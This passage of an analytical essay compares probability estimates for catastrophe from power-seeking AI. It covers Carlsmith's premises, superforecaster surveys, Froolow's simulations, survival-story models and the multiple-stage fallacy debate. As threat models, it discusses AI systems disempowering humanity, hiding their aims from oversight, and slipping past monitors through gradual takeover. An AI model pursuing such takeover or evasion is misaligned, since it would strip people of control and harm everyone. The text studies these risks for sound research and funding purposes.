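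They gave the last three premises much lower probabilities than Carlsmith did. Multiplied together, his figures come to 25 per cent and theirs to 0.5 per cent, about 49 times lower. Premise 5 accounts for most of that gap, because his 40 per cent is eight times their 5 per cent. His figures for premises 4 and 6 are each about two and a half times theirs.

Working alone, the forecasters gave disempowerment a median probability of 13.5 per cent, with individual answers ranging from zero to 70 per cent. The median fell to 5 per cent after they saw one another's views and more people joined. In another exercise, superforecasters agreed with AI specialists on many predictions about AI's progress but still put the risk much lower. The modellers who later built an interactive version of Carlsmith's argument suspected that such low estimates reflected a general distrust of long, abstract arguments,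 which often go wrong in ways nobody foresaw.

That kind of distrust is a reasonable ground for doubting the argument as a whole, but premise 5 is narrower. It is about whether people could still contain the systems after the trillion dollars of damage had happened, when the argument would no longer be abstract. Someone who thinks they could needs a reason to expect the response to work.

The forecasters also disagreed widely, which the medians don't show. When they worked alone, their answers on premise 4 ranged from 0.001 per cent to 100 per cent. The AI experts among them were less worried, with a median of 13.5 per cent on that premise compared with 40 per cent for the others. On premise 6, nine of the 21 answered 95 per cent or more and eight answered 20 per cent or less, so few answers were close to the median of 76.5 per cent.

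Some forecasters may have had unusual views about whether disempowerment would be bad, but others may have answered a different question from the one asked. One forecaster gave disempowerment a 0.1 per cent chance of happening, and a 0.1 per cent chance of being a catastrophe if it did. The second estimate could be a considered opinion, since some philosophers doubt that losing control would make the future worse, or the forecaster could have forgotten to assume that disempowerment had already occurred.

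### Why Carlsmith moved only a little

Carlsmith gave three main reasons for not moving far towards the superforecasters. Their written arguments had not persuaded him, he was unsure how much to trust bare numbers on questions about the distant future, and he had already taken into account that many thoughtful people put the risk lower than he does. He was especially unwilling to defer on premise 6, which he regards as largely ethical.

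His doubt about long-range forecasts is fair. Nobody has a record of accurate predictions about 2070. On questions with nearer dates, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that superforecasters and specialists were about equally accurate overall. His point about the written arguments is weaker, as he partly acknowledges. People can agree on which considerations matter but weigh them differently, and a good forecaster may weigh them better without being able to explain why in writing.

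He did become somewhat less worried, though he gave no new percentage. He reasoned that if higher numbers from the superforecasters would have made him more worried, lower numbers had to make him less so. Financial markets and most academic economists weren't expecting AI to cause explosive growth either, which gave him two more reasons to be sceptical of his own view.

That seems a sensible response to premises 5 and 6, where the forecasters disagreed widely. But if he discounts their low figures there, he can't rely heavily on their high figures for the earlier premises, which came from the same people using the same method. The final forecasts also date from May 2023, before the agent break-ins of 2026. Those incidents mainly raise the probability of premise 3, which the superforecasters already considered more likely than he did.

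### Why the premises do not multiply to one per cent

The superforecasters' medians for the six premises multiply to 0.2 per cent, but their median for the overall risk was 1 per cent. That is higher than even the 0.5 per cent their first five medians multiply to, although a catastrophe that requires all six premises can't be more likely than the first five being true together. No one person could consistently hold all these views, but a group's medians can conflict like this even if every member is consistent, because the median for each premise may come from a different person.

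A simpler case with averages shows how. Suppose half a group gives each of two premises 90 per cent, and the other half gives each 10 per cent. The worried half puts the chance that both are true at 81 per cent and the unworried half at 1 per cent. There are at least three ways to combine their views:

| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| Multiply each person's two figures, then average the results | 41% |
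| Average the group's figures for each premise, then multiply | 25% |
| Take the geometric mean of the odds on both being true | 17% |

The middle method gives a lower answer than the top one because it uses only the average for each premise, 50 per cent. Those averages don't show that a person who is worried about one premise tends to be worried about the other.

Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. They are about 4.26 for the worried half (0.81 / 0.19) and 0.0101 for the unworried half (0.01 / 0.99). With two equal halves, the geometric mean is the square root of the product of the two odds, or about 0.21, which converts back to a probability of 17 per cent. This method gives very small probabilities much more influence than an ordinary average does, since an ordinary average hardly changes whether a sceptic puts the chance at one in a thousand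 or one in a million.

Multiplying the forecasters' median estimates for each premise can overstate or understate their median overall estimate. In the first round, the product was 0.9 per cent and the overall median was 0.3 per cent. By the final round, the product had fallen to 0.2 per cent and the overall median had risen to 1 per cent. Whether the group seems to have become much more or much less worried therefore depends on which figure is used.

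Some forecasters' answers were also inconsistent. One gave six answers that multiply to 0.4 per cent, then put the overall risk at 15 per cent. Another gave answers that multiply to less than 0.01 per cent, but put the overall risk at 5 per cent. The survey included a question about this, because splitting an argument into steps may push people towards low totals. These forecasters might have trusted their overall impression more than the steps, or misread one of the conditions.

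Twenty of the 21 original forecasters gave a usable number for every premise. Multiplying each forecaster's six figures together gives a median of about 0.14 per cent and an average of about 1.5 per cent. More than half of that average comes from one forecaster who was certain of premises 3 and 4, and without that person it would be 0.7 per cent. An average reflects the views of a worried minority, but in a group this small it can depend mostly on whether one particular person took part.

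### Changing the question

Good Judgment also asked its forecasters about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that can match people across a wide range of intellectual work. Their final median estimates of the chance that AGI would exist were 12 per cent by 2043, 40 per cent by 2070 and 60 per cent by 2100. Assuming AGI by 2070, they saw a 6 per cent chance that loss of control over it would cause extinction or drastically curtail humanity's potential by 2200.

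Multiplying 40 per cent by 6 per cent gives 2.4 per cent. That is more than twice the group's overall figure for Carlsmith's argument and about twelve times the product of its medians for the six premises. The 2.4 per cent leaves out any catastrophe from AGI that arrives after 2070.

Part of the difference must come from the date, since 2200 allows another 130 years for something to go wrong. The AGI question is also broader, because it covers any loss of control with a bad enough result, while Carlsmith's premises describe one particular route to catastrophe. And the forecasters answered it with a single estimate instead of multiplying several. Good Judgment did not ask the same question with only the date changed, so we can't tell how much each difference contributed.

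Telling forecasters to assume that the technology will exist can also change their estimates a lot. *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* reports that superforecasters in an earlier tournament more than quadrupled their estimate of extinction risk from AI when they had to assume AGI by 2070.

The 40 per cent for AGI is also only half the 80 per cent the group gave APS systems by the same year. Carlsmith notes that both figures can be right, because the thresholds differ. An APS system needs to outperform the best people at only one powerful skill, such as hacking. But if the forecasters had fairly modest systems in mind when they answered premise 1, that might explain why they thought such systems so unlikely to disempower humanity. Both their 80 per cent and their 5 per cent would then apply to weaker systems than the ones Carlsmith describes.

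The superforecasters' estimate of 6 per cent, which assumes the relevant technology exists, is fairly close to Carlsmith's original view. Dividing his 5.1 per cent total by his 65 per cent for premise 1 gives about 8 per cent, though his figure is for a catastrophe by 2070. Judged by the product of the six premises, however, the group looks about 25 times less worried than he was.

The same people therefore gave answers that imply a probability of catastrophe between 0.2 and 2.4 per cent, depending on the question asked and how the probability is calculated. If AI led another problem by a factor of a thousand, a twelvefold difference would still leave it well ahead, but it could easily reverse the order of AI and engineered pandemics, which 80,000 Hours regards as nearly tied. These figures don't support treating catastrophe as nearly certain, but they are all well above one in a million.

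### Froolow's simulation

Froolow (2022) argued in *'Dissolving' AI Risk* that people who multiply the probabilities of the premises make a statistical mistake and so overestimate the risk. Froolow, who works in health economics, wrote the essay for a Future Fund contest. The fund put the chance of catastrophe from loss of control at 15 per cent if AGI arrived by 2070, and it offered prizes for arguments that would change this estimate.

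Froolow searched LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum for arguments that gave a probability for each step. He found only Carlsmith's report and ten reviews of it. Since Carlsmith's deadline and wording didn't match the fund's question, he surveyed 42 people from the AI risk community, 14 of whom considered themselves at least marginally expert.

| Step, assuming AGI exists and the earlier steps are true | Average answer |
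|---|---|
| People have strong incentives to build and use AGI | 97.2% |
| Aligned systems are at first much harder to build than misaligned ones that look attractive | 72.8% |
| Nobody deliberately gives AGI a catastrophic task | 62.5% |
| AGI meets situations that give it the power to do great damage | 85.1% |
| The problem grows until nearly everyone is permanently disempowered | 57.0% |
| That is an existential catastrophe | 87.2% |
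| All six multiplied | 18.7% |

When asked directly, the same people gave an average of 23.2 per cent. They put the probability of disempowerment at 57 per cent, more than eleven times the superforecasters' final figure, although they were answering a somewhat different question. The sample probably over-represents people who worry about AI, because they are more likely to join AI forums and fill in a survey about it.

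Froolow then simulated 5,000 imaginary worlds. For each world, he drew one respondent's answer at random for every step and multiplied the answers to get the risk. The risk was below 3 per cent in about half of the worlds, and 50 per cent or more in about 5 per cent of them. The essay's headline figure was the geometric mean of the odds, 1.6 per cent.

He took the method from Sandberg, Drexler and Ord, who had used it on the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why we see no aliens when simple estimates suggest there should be many. He explained it with an example from the blogger Scott Alexander, in which God tosses a coin and makes ten billion alien civilisations on heads and none on tails. The average is five billion, but seeing none would not be mysterious, because it happens half the time.

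The argument about AI multiplies the probabilities of six steps, so a high probability for one step can't make up for a low probability for another. Six steps at 60 per cent each multiply to 4.7 per cent. If four steps are at 60 per cent and the fifth is at 10 per cent, the product is 1.3 per cent, even if the sixth is at 100 per cent. When people disagree widely, a set of answers drawn at random will often contain at least one very low number. Most of the imaginary worlds built from such sets therefore have a lower risk than the average across all of them.

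Froolow is right about that, but it doesn't mean that the average risk is lower than people thought. If we draw an answer to each premise at random from the group in the earlier example, the four equally likely products are 81, 9, 9 and 1 per cent. Three of them are 9 per cent or less, but the average of all four is 25 per cent, the same as if we had averaged the answers to each premise first and then multiplied. If the draws are independent, spreading out the answers makes low-risk worlds more common without changing the ordinary average.

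Drawing at random also mixes different people's answers. In the example, nobody gave one premise 90 per cent and the other 10 per cent, but half the simulated worlds combine them that way. Keeping each person's answers together would raise the average from 25 to 41 per cent. If Froolow's respondents who gave one premise a high probability tended to give others high probabilities too, his simulation understated the average risk.

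### Which average should a donor use?

A reader who worked for FTX's foundation calculated the arithmetic mean of Froolow's simulated risks as 9.65 per cent, about six times the headline figure, and argued that anyone deciding how to spend money needs the higher number. The survey averages multiply to 18.7 per cent, but they were probably not arithmetic means, because the mean of a product of independent draws equals the product of their means.

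Suppose, for example, that someone tosses a fair coin to choose between two urns. In one urn, 1 per cent of the balls are red, and in the other, 49 per cent are. You draw a ball from the chosen urn without knowing which it is, and you win $80 if the ball is red and lose $20 if it isn't. The chance of drawing red is 25 per cent, so the bet gains $5 on average. The geometric mean of the odds gives a chance of only 9 per cent, so anyone who relied on it would wrongly turn down the bet.

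The case for the geometric mean is stronger when several forecasters have studied the same evidence and disagree. If their odds are 1 to 10, 1 to 100 and 1 to 1,000, the geometric mean is 1 to 100, a natural compromise, whereas an ordinary average would mostly reflect the highest estimate. Froolow preferred the geometric mean for this reason, but he accepted that there was a case for the ordinary average and said the spread of results mattered more to him than either.

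His simulated worlds don't fit either case well, because they are made from different people's opinions, as in the forecasting case, but he describes them as worlds we might live in, as in the urn case. If one expert says 1 per cent and another says 49 per cent, that doesn't mean the true risk is equally likely to be either. Still, a donor who has settled on some spread of possible risks should act on the ordinary average of that spread. The 1.6 per cent figure is a defensible summary of a divided community's views, but it shouldn't replace the average in a calculation of expected value.

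Froolow advised spending more on finding out whether we live in a low-risk or a high-risk world, particularly by studying whether people could contain a misbehaving system. This advice doesn't depend on which average is right. If half of all worlds are nearly safe, learning which kind we are in could prevent a lot of wasted effort or show that we need to do much more.

But the foundation's employee pointed out that one can divide the same total risk into worlds in many ways. A 10 per cent risk could be an even chance of 9.9 or 10.1 per cent, an even chance of 1 or 19 per cent, or a one-in-ten chance of near-certain disaster. The value of extra work depends on how much of the risk it can remove, and a donor can't infer this from the fact that most simulated worlds are low-risk.

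### When events can happen in any order

In a second essay, for a contest run by Open Philanthropy, Froolow changed the structure of the model. Carlsmith's premises work like a series of weighted coin tosses that must all go badly. Froolow objected that this leaves out time, because a catastrophe may need several more years of mistakes and will not happen if researchers solve alignment during those years.

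He rebuilt the argument as a race between three outcomes: AI escapes control and causes a catastrophe, somebody solves alignment, or another catastrophe occurs, such as a pandemic or an asteroid impact. Each step takes an uncertain amount of time, and whichever outcome happens first prevents the others. Across thousands of simulations, the chance of catastrophe from out-of-control AI was 6.7 per cent, compared with 9.8 per cent when he ignored timing.

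The starting figure of 9.8 per cent came from the same survey as the 1.6 per cent headline figure and is very close to the ordinary average that the critic had calculated. Switching from one kind of average to the other changed the estimate about sixfold, while adding the race reduced it by only a third.

Even that reduction may be too large. Froolow's model assumes that alignment arrives all at once and removes the risk completely, which he admitted was unrealistic. A partial solution that works on today's systems but fails on later ones would win the race in his model without making anyone safe for long. Some respondents may also have taken future alignment research into account when they estimated how likely people were to lose control, in which case the model counts its benefit twice. Still, the value of delaying dangerous systems does depend on what researchers do with the extra time,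 and a series of coin tosses can't represent that.

### A model with adjustable assumptions

Froolow expected the Modelling Transformative AI Risk (MTAIR) project to improve on his survey. The project later published an interactive model of Carlsmith's argument, in which users can enter their own probabilities and see how the result changes. The model separates disagreement between experts from each expert's uncertainty about the outcome. It also lets users compare the argument with more general reasons for doubt, such as the fact that investors don't seem to expect AI to transform the economy soon.

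The project's members hoped the model would help people who disagree about AI find out exactly where they differ. They gave the example of a dispute over old oil platforms off Santa Barbara, where a shared model helped 20 of 22 organisations agree on a plan. But engineers could inspect the platforms, while people entering a probability for premise 5 have nothing comparable to measure. The model can therefore show that they disagree about containment without helping them agree.

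Participants at a workshop on the model found that the trillion dollars of damage in premise 4 didn't suit every kind of takeover. AI systems might gain power quietly through manipulation and economic pressure, or so quickly that no disaster came first. Someone who considers a quiet takeover the main danger could reasonably give premise 4 a low probability and still be very worried.

Premise 3 also covers several different situations. Even if safe systems are much harder to build, careful developers might have built some that could help defend against dangerous ones built by others, or every system might be unsafe. A forecaster estimating premise 4 has to weigh all these situations together. The workshop participants suggested splitting premise 3 into one question about whether people will build misaligned systems and another about how hard it is to build aligned ones. The superforecasters'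 estimates for premise 4 varied enormously, perhaps partly because they interpreted the premises differently.

The participants recommended giving general reasons for doubt as much weight as the argument. The result then depends on which average is used. If the argument suggests a 10 per cent risk and the general considerations suggest 0.1 per cent, an ordinary average gives about 5 per cent and the geometric mean of the odds gives about 1 per cent. The participants also thought that Carlsmith's structure is biased towards optimism, because it treats catastrophe as something that happens only if a series of things all go wrong. They warned that a model in which survival requires everything to go right would be equally biased towards pessimism.

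## Arguing from the ways humanity could survive

Carlsmith's argument lists what would have to go wrong for AI to cause a catastrophe. One can also assume that AI will become dangerous and list what would have to go right. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2025), in *AI Survival Stories*, do this with an argument that has only two premises:

1. AI systems will become extremely powerful.
2. If AI systems become extremely powerful, they will destroy humanity.

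The argument is valid, so humanity survives AI only if one of the premises is false. The three philosophers describe four ways a premise could be false. Premise 1 is false if a scientific barrier stops AI progress, or if humanity bans AI research. Premise 2 is false if powerful systems have goals that leave people unharmed (alignment), or if people can reliably detect and disable the systems that would destroy them (oversight).

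They use "destroy" to mean extinction, a drastic fall in population that lasts thousands of years, or domination by AI so complete that people can no longer make meaningful choices about their lives. AI systems that took over government but left people free in private would not count. They look a few thousand years ahead, while Carlsmith stops at 2070.

### Four ways out and their difficulties

A scientific barrier would have to be close to permanent to protect humanity over such a long period. Some critics of current AI think that enlarging language models will never produce good planners, or that developers will run out of human text to train them on. Cappelen and colleagues reply that such problems may matter for the next few decades but hardly over millennia. They add that AI could threaten humanity without being superintelligent, if millions of systems at roughly human level ran much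 of the economy and the armed forces. If so, the danger doesn't depend on the runaway self-improvement that Thorstad doubts.

A ban would have to last as long as the danger. Governments would need to agree that AI was dangerous enough to justify giving up its benefits, and each would have to trust its rivals to stop too. An accident might persuade them, but a small one probably wouldn't be enough. One that killed half of humanity surely would be, but it is much less likely. The record on lesser disasters is mixed. The Hindenburg fire ended the development of airships, but cars kill over a million people a year and nobody has banned them. The AI break-ins of 2026 led two companies to pause some of their work, far short of a worldwide ban.

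Alignment could work without giving AI systems good values, since a system that cared only about obscure mathematics might be safe enough. Cappelen and colleagues doubt that people could rely on such indifference, because the system would still compete with people for resources and might resist their attempts to control it. Even if it left for space and harmed nobody, AI companies would have nothing to sell, so they would build another that stayed. In a later reply to critics, Cappelen and colleagues also doubt that people could deter systems vastly more powerful than themselves.

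Cappelen and colleagues' case against oversight is mainly that small risks add up over time, since every safeguard depends on something fallible, such as a human supervisor or an off switch. If the chance of disaster were one in 10,000 each year, it would reach about 26 per cent over 3,000 years. But this assumes that the yearly risk stays the same. If it started at one in 10,000 and halved every fifty years, the total would stay below 1 per cent however long people waited. Cappelen and colleagues expect new abilities to keep creating periods in which safety lags behind, and they think developers would use any safety margin to build something more powerful. That is a reason to doubt that the risk would fall smoothly, but it doesn't show that it would never fall.

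The four ways humanity could survive call for different work, and some of it conflicts. If a safety technology stops an AI system from destroying a city in 2030, people may not be frightened enough to ban further research, and in 2040 a stronger system could get past the same technology and destroy humanity. Cappelen and colleagues suggest that some safety researchers should prepare to turn an accident into a ban, though they don't conclude that people should let accidents happen. A donor's money spent on one way of surviving can therefore make another less likely, so the benefits of different safety projects may not simply add up.

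### Working out the risk

Cappelen and colleagues compare the four ways out to four weighted coins. Humanity tosses them in turn and survives as soon as one lands heads. The chance of doom is the chance that all four land tails:

chance of doom = P(no barrier) × P(no ban, given no barrier) × P(no alignment, given neither) × P(no oversight, given none of the others)

They work through several imaginary people's estimates. Each percentage in the middle columns is the chance that a way of surviving succeeds if the ones to its left have failed.

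| | Barrier | Ban | Alignment | Oversight | Chance of doom |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% |
| Someone hopeful about alignment | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% |
| Someone hopeful about a ban | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 47.9% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 65.6% |

For the pessimist, each way out fails with a probability of 90 per cent, and 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 is about 0.66. The strong optimist's chance of success is nine times the pessimist's at every step, which makes the pessimist's chance of doom 6,561 times the optimist's. (The preprint describes this as a gap in the chance of survival, but on that measure the optimist is only about three times as hopeful.)

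Cappelen and colleagues think the difficulties rule out the strong optimist's numbers, and they put the risk at 5 per cent or more. They point out that someone who gives a barrier or a ban an 80 per cent chance of saving humanity still needs 75 per cent confidence in alignment and oversight together to get the risk down to 5 per cent. But giving each of the four ways a 70 per cent chance would put the risk at only 0.8 per cent. The difficulties make 90 per cent look too high for each way, but they don't show that 50 per cent is more reasonable than 70.

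Their 5 per cent also doesn't support Carlsmith's original 5 per cent, because it covers thousands of years, while his is the chance of a catastrophe by 2070. Someone could accept their figure and still think that hardly any of the danger falls in this century, when today's donors have the most influence.

### The same sum from the other side

Carlsmith's method and the one that starts from survival both multiply the probabilities of things that must all happen before humanity is lost, so both give a lower risk as more are added. Six premises at 50 per cent each give 1.6 per cent, compared with 6.25 per cent for four. Similarly, a fifth way to survive, also at 50 per cent, would halve the moderate optimist's risk to about 3 per cent. Denying any of Carlsmith's premises gives a way to survive, so his 40 per cent for disempowerment is also a 60 per cent chance that people contain the damage.

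Reluctance to believe speculative stories raises the estimate of doom when people start from the ways humanity could survive, and lowers it when they estimate the chance of disaster directly. For example, a person who dislikes bold predictions may give a worldwide ban lasting thousands of years a 10 per cent chance of success, and so a 90 per cent chance of failure. The same person may also give only a 10 per cent chance that AI systems will disempower nearly everyone.

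Cappelen and colleagues see this as an advantage, because sceptics have to explain how humanity will survive instead of just criticising stories of disaster. *AI survival stories, types of risk, and the precautionary principle* (2025), a commentary on their paper, describes the method as assuming that powerful AI will destroy humanity and then looking for outcomes in which people are saved. The exercise can expose assumptions that sceptics have never examined. But the burden of proof is a rule for conducting a debate, so shifting it to sceptics doesn't change how likely humanity is to survive.

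### The multiple-stage fallacy

About ten years ago Yudkowsky coined the term "multiple stage fallacy" for making almost any claim look improbable by splitting it into many stages, giving each a moderate probability and multiplying the probabilities. He identified three mistakes people make in doing this. They don't update enough on the assumption that the earlier stages have happened, they overlook other routes to the same result, and they avoid probabilities close to 100 per cent.

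One of his examples was the forecaster Nate Silver's 2015 estimate of Donald Trump's chance of winning the Republican nomination. Silver listed six stages at which the campaign might fail, gave Trump a 50 per cent chance of surviving each, and arrived at about 2 per cent. But a candidate who has survived three stages has shown that his support is hard to shake. If Trump's chance at each of the last three stages were 90 per cent, his overall chance would be about 9 per cent.

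The effect can be much larger. Suppose a coin has either two heads or two tails, and you don't know which. The chance of ten heads in a row is one in two. Multiplying ten separate even chances would give one in 1,024, which is wrong because the first toss shows which coin you have.

Yudkowsky's critics reply that the multiplication is valid if each probability assumes the earlier stages have happened, as Carlsmith's do. If the answer is wrong, at least one of the inputs is wrong, or the stages don't cover every route to the outcome. People also make the opposite mistake, the conjunction fallacy, when they find a detailed story convincing and forget that every added detail makes it less likely.

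*Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, by the blogger Jeff Kaufman, defends the method for making predictions. Kaufman had used it to estimate whether cryonics, freezing dead people in the hope of reviving them later, would work. He wanted it to work, and he chose the probability at which he would sign up before building his model. He thinks that listing the steps makes people consider each one and corrects their habit of assuming that plans will go smoothly. *Multiple stages of fallacy* (2023), a LessWrong post, however, claims with 75 per cent confidence that the method gives systematically low answers.

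Whether those answers are too low or too high depends on what one splits up. Suppose somebody argues that AI developers must solve 24 separate problems to avoid disaster, and generously gives them a 95 per cent chance of solving each. Multiplying those chances gives only a 29 per cent chance of survival. A 90 per cent chance of survival would require about 99.6 per cent on every problem, which few people would feel entitled to give. But the problems may not be independent, since a team that has solved twenty of them is probably good at solving the rest.

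### Many ways to fail

Nate Soares thinks Carlsmith divides the wrong outcome into conditions. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* (2021), Soares agreed that the chance of catastrophe by 2070 is at least 5 per cent, but called that number much too low. *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, contrasts Carlsmith's conjunctive model, in which catastrophe requires all of the conditions, with Soares's disjunctive model, in which any one of several conditions is enough.

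Extra conditions raise the risk in a disjunctive model. If there are five independent routes to catastrophe and each has a 10 per cent chance, the chance of avoiding them all is 0.9⁵, so the risk is 41 per cent. If the five routes always occur together, the risk is still 10 per cent, and if no two can occur together, it is 50 per cent. We therefore learn little about the total risk from a list of possible disasters until we know how much they overlap.

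*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) sorts events in which AI helps to kill all or almost all humans into five categories that don't overlap. The categories are based on who, if anyone, intended to kill: nobody, a state, an institution such as a company, an individual or small group, or an AI system. Each event goes into the first category that fits, so the five probabilities would add up to the total risk, and survival requires preventing all five. Critch and Tsimerman show that there are several kinds of danger, but they give no probabilities, and the five kinds could all be very unlikely.

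It does expose gaps in other models. In their example of unintended killing, robots gain legal rights, do nearly all the work and become most of the world's consumers. Farming becomes less profitable than covering the land with solar panels, and most people starve. This could happen without any system planning to destroy humanity, so a monitor that looked for such plans would find nothing in time. The oversight that Cappelen and colleagues describe is mainly a search for systems with destructive goals, so an estimate of its reliability based on how well it finds them would miss this danger.

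Eli Lifland, a forecaster who reviewed Carlsmith's report, made a related complaint. Carlsmith's premises are about how people might avoid a catastrophe, but Lifland would rather ask how they could reach a position where catastrophe is extremely unlikely, as a board-game player looks for positions that nearly guarantee a win. One such position might be a slowdown among the leading developers, with trustworthy AI systems helping to catch dangerous ones.

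Lifland's reason is that readers of Carlsmith's premises tend to imagine one dangerous system and judge whether people could stop it. But lasting safety requires that no developer anywhere releases a system that can take over. If ten developers each had an independent 10 per cent chance of releasing one, the chance that at least one did would be about 65 per cent. Lifland therefore thinks some of the premises may deserve very high probabilities, which Carlsmith warned that people hesitate to give.

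Carlsmith replied that asking about good futures in general would bring in too much, including human misuse of obedient AI and risks unrelated to AI. But he agreed that people need to reach a state in which nobody releases systems that disempower humanity, and that his report could have made this clearer.

Lifland nevertheless used Carlsmith's six premises and got 30 per cent, about six times Carlsmith's original figure. They gave the same figures for the first and last premises and differed only on the middle four. A conjunctive model can therefore produce a high estimate, though it may bias people towards a low one. Lifland put the risk from AI by any route at 35 to 40 per cent, so the routes that the premises leave out added only 5 to 10 percentage points.

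### The five stages of Bentham's Bulldog

A recent dispute shows how hard it is to tell a fair estimate from a fallacious one. The philosophy blogger Bentham's Bulldog reviewed Yudkowsky and Soares's book and rejected their near-certainty of doom. He listed five things that could prevent it and gave each a probability, assuming the earlier ones had failed.

| What could prevent doom | Chance that it does | Risk left if it is the last defence |
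|---|---|---|
| Nobody builds superintelligent agents | 10% | 90% |
| Ordinary training makes them safe enough | 70% | 27% |
| Better alignment methods succeed | 70% | 8.1% |
| Near misses lead people to shut dangerous systems down | 60% | 3.2% |
| AI turns out to be unable to defeat humanity | 20% | 2.6% |

These survival stories are like those Cappelen and colleagues use, and they led him to a figure below the philosophers' minimum. He still finds it alarming, and urges readers to consider jobs in alignment. He denies committing the fallacy Yudkowsky describes, because at each stage he assumed that the earlier defences had failed. He argues that an AI that had got past most of the defences would not be nearly certain to get past the rest, whereas Trump's campaign was nearly certain to clear its remaining hurdles once it had cleared most of them.

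Max Harms, an alignment researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky and Soares also work, replied in *Bentham's Bulldog is wrong about AI risk*. He argues that the reasons given for hope at a later stage must account for the failure of the earlier ones, and that just saying "given that the earlier stages failed" isn't enough. For instance, the Bulldog's reasons for hope at the third stage include steering a system's drives through reinforcement learning, but that stage only matters if ordinary training, which includes reinforcement learning, has already failed.

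Harms would merge the two alignment stages. Together they give alignment a 91 per cent chance of success (1 − 0.3 × 0.3), which looks much bolder than two separate estimates of 70 per cent. If the Bulldog instead gave alignment a 70 per cent chance across all methods, his total would rise from 2.6 to 8.6 per cent. Harms took the first alignment stage to cover only training on human feedback, until a commenter pointed out that the Bulldog meant this as shorthand for current methods in general. Harms conceded that much of his criticism of that stage might then fail. But the broader reading strengthens his point about double counting, because it leaves fewer methods that could still work at the next stage.

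Harms is less convincing on near misses. He says that an AI system would have to do something frightening, and people would have to notice, unite against it, win, and then ban the technology more or less permanently. If each of these five steps has an 80 per cent chance, there is only a one-in-three chance that all of them happen. Harms is deliberately using the Bulldog's method against him, but his calculation has the same flaw he complains of. People who had united and defeated a dangerous AI would be far more willing than usual to ban the technology, so 80 per cent may be too low for the last step.

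He also points out that the stages leave out misuse, a gradual loss of influence, and a single rogue system in a world of mostly safe ones. The Bulldog had partly allowed for this by estimating a roughly 8 per cent chance that AI causes extinction or permanent disempowerment in other ways. If that estimate doesn't overlap with the figure that drew the criticism, his total is close to 11 per cent, about four times the criticised figure.

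Harms proposes keeping only two stages: whether people build superintelligence, and whether things go well if they do. This prevents double counting between different kinds of alignment, but it also hides what the two men disagree about. The Bulldog's numbers imply a risk of about 3 per cent if people build superintelligence, and Harms regards anything under 5 per cent as overconfident or uninformed. Those figures are fairly close, but the five stages reveal a much larger disagreement over whether today's AI systems are already aligned (the Bulldog thinks they mostly are) or merely too weak to do much harm.

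### Checking a breakdown

Merging and splitting stages is a useful test for any estimate of this kind. If someone gives 70 per cent to each of two stages but can't accept 91 per cent for the pair, one of those numbers has to change. The test works equally well on a pessimist who lists 24 problems and gives each a 5 per cent chance of killing everyone.

Describing the world in which each estimate applies also helps. Oversight matters only once alignment has failed, perhaps because systems learned to hide their aims, and such systems are also harder to catch. If the moderate optimist in the earlier table therefore lowered the chance of successful oversight from 50 to 20 per cent, the risk would rise from 6.25 to 10 per cent. Cappelen and colleagues partly acknowledge that failures of alignment and oversight are linked, since they say that conflict between AI systems and people would make both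 harder to prevent.

The list needs an entry for routes to survival and to disaster that nobody has thought of. Cappelen and colleagues mention adding "other survival stories", which would lower their estimate of the risk, but leave this to the reader. An unforeseen route to disaster would raise Carlsmith's estimate. Every line of the list also has to use the same date and the same meaning of "catastrophe".

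Finally, a person can estimate the chances of safety and catastrophe separately and check whether the estimates are consistent. Suppose someone thinks that, by 2070, Carlsmith's route to catastrophe has a 5 per cent chance and the kind of lasting safety Lifland describes has a 50 per cent chance. The remaining 45 per cent has to cover every other catastrophe and every future in which people are still in danger but have been lucky so far. If 45 per cent seems too high for those outcomes, at least one of the two estimates is too low.

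## The short argument that a one per cent risk is enough

Estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe run from a fraction of 1 per cent to near-certainty, and splitting the argument into stages hasn't made them converge. Some people argue that a donor doesn't need to resolve this dispute, because even a 1 per cent chance of AI killing everyone within a lifetime would be enough to give it priority, whatever one thinks about future generations.

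### Nanda's thresholds and Chappell's steps

Neel Nanda, the researcher whom 80,000 Hours advised as an undergraduate, made one version of the argument in 2022, soon after he joined Anthropic. His *Simplify EA Pitches to "Holy Shit, X-Risk"* urged people who introduce newcomers to effective altruism to leave out most of the moral philosophy. He thought most of the movement's main conclusions would be supported if AI had at least a 1 per cent chance of causing human extinction within his lifetime, or if biological risks had at least a 0.1 per cent chance. His own estimate for AI was 10 to 20 per cent, so he meant 1 per cent as a floor.

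His reasons were partly practical, since every extra claim in an unfamiliar argument makes it easier to lose the listener. The philosophy also made no important difference to his own plans. He works on AI safety full-time, even though he cares more about people alive today than about people in the distant future and doesn't really think of himself as a longtermist (someone who holds that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority).

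With those values, his argument also doesn't require everyone to die. For someone who mainly counts the living, Parfit's war that kills 99 per cent of people is almost as bad as one that kills everyone. A disaster on that scale is also easier to imagine, since extinction, as Nanda points out, would have to include Australian farmers and the crews of nuclear submarines.

Chappell (2026), in *The Basic Argument for AI Safety*, offers a more recent version in numbered steps. Shortened a little, they are:

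1. People will develop artificial superintelligence sooner or later, and there is at least a 1 per cent chance that they will do it within five years.
2. The stakes are so high that nobody can be confident humanity would survive it for long.
3. Even if AI improves gradually, people could plausibly lose their influence bit by bit.
4. People should not neglect credible near-term risks of extinction or disempowerment. A 1 per cent chance, within a decade, of a technology that humanity might not survive is such a risk.

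So AI risk warrants urgent investigation and precautions.

The 1 per cent here is the chance that superintelligence arrives, while Nanda's is the chance that AI kills everyone. If superintelligence had a 1 per cent chance of arriving and a 10 per cent chance of then destroying humanity, the risk would be 0.1 per cent, a tenth of Nanda's threshold. Chappell, a philosopher, was writing for colleagues who think AI safety isn't worth discussing, and his conclusion is suitably modest. Someone could accept it and still rank several other global problems above AI.

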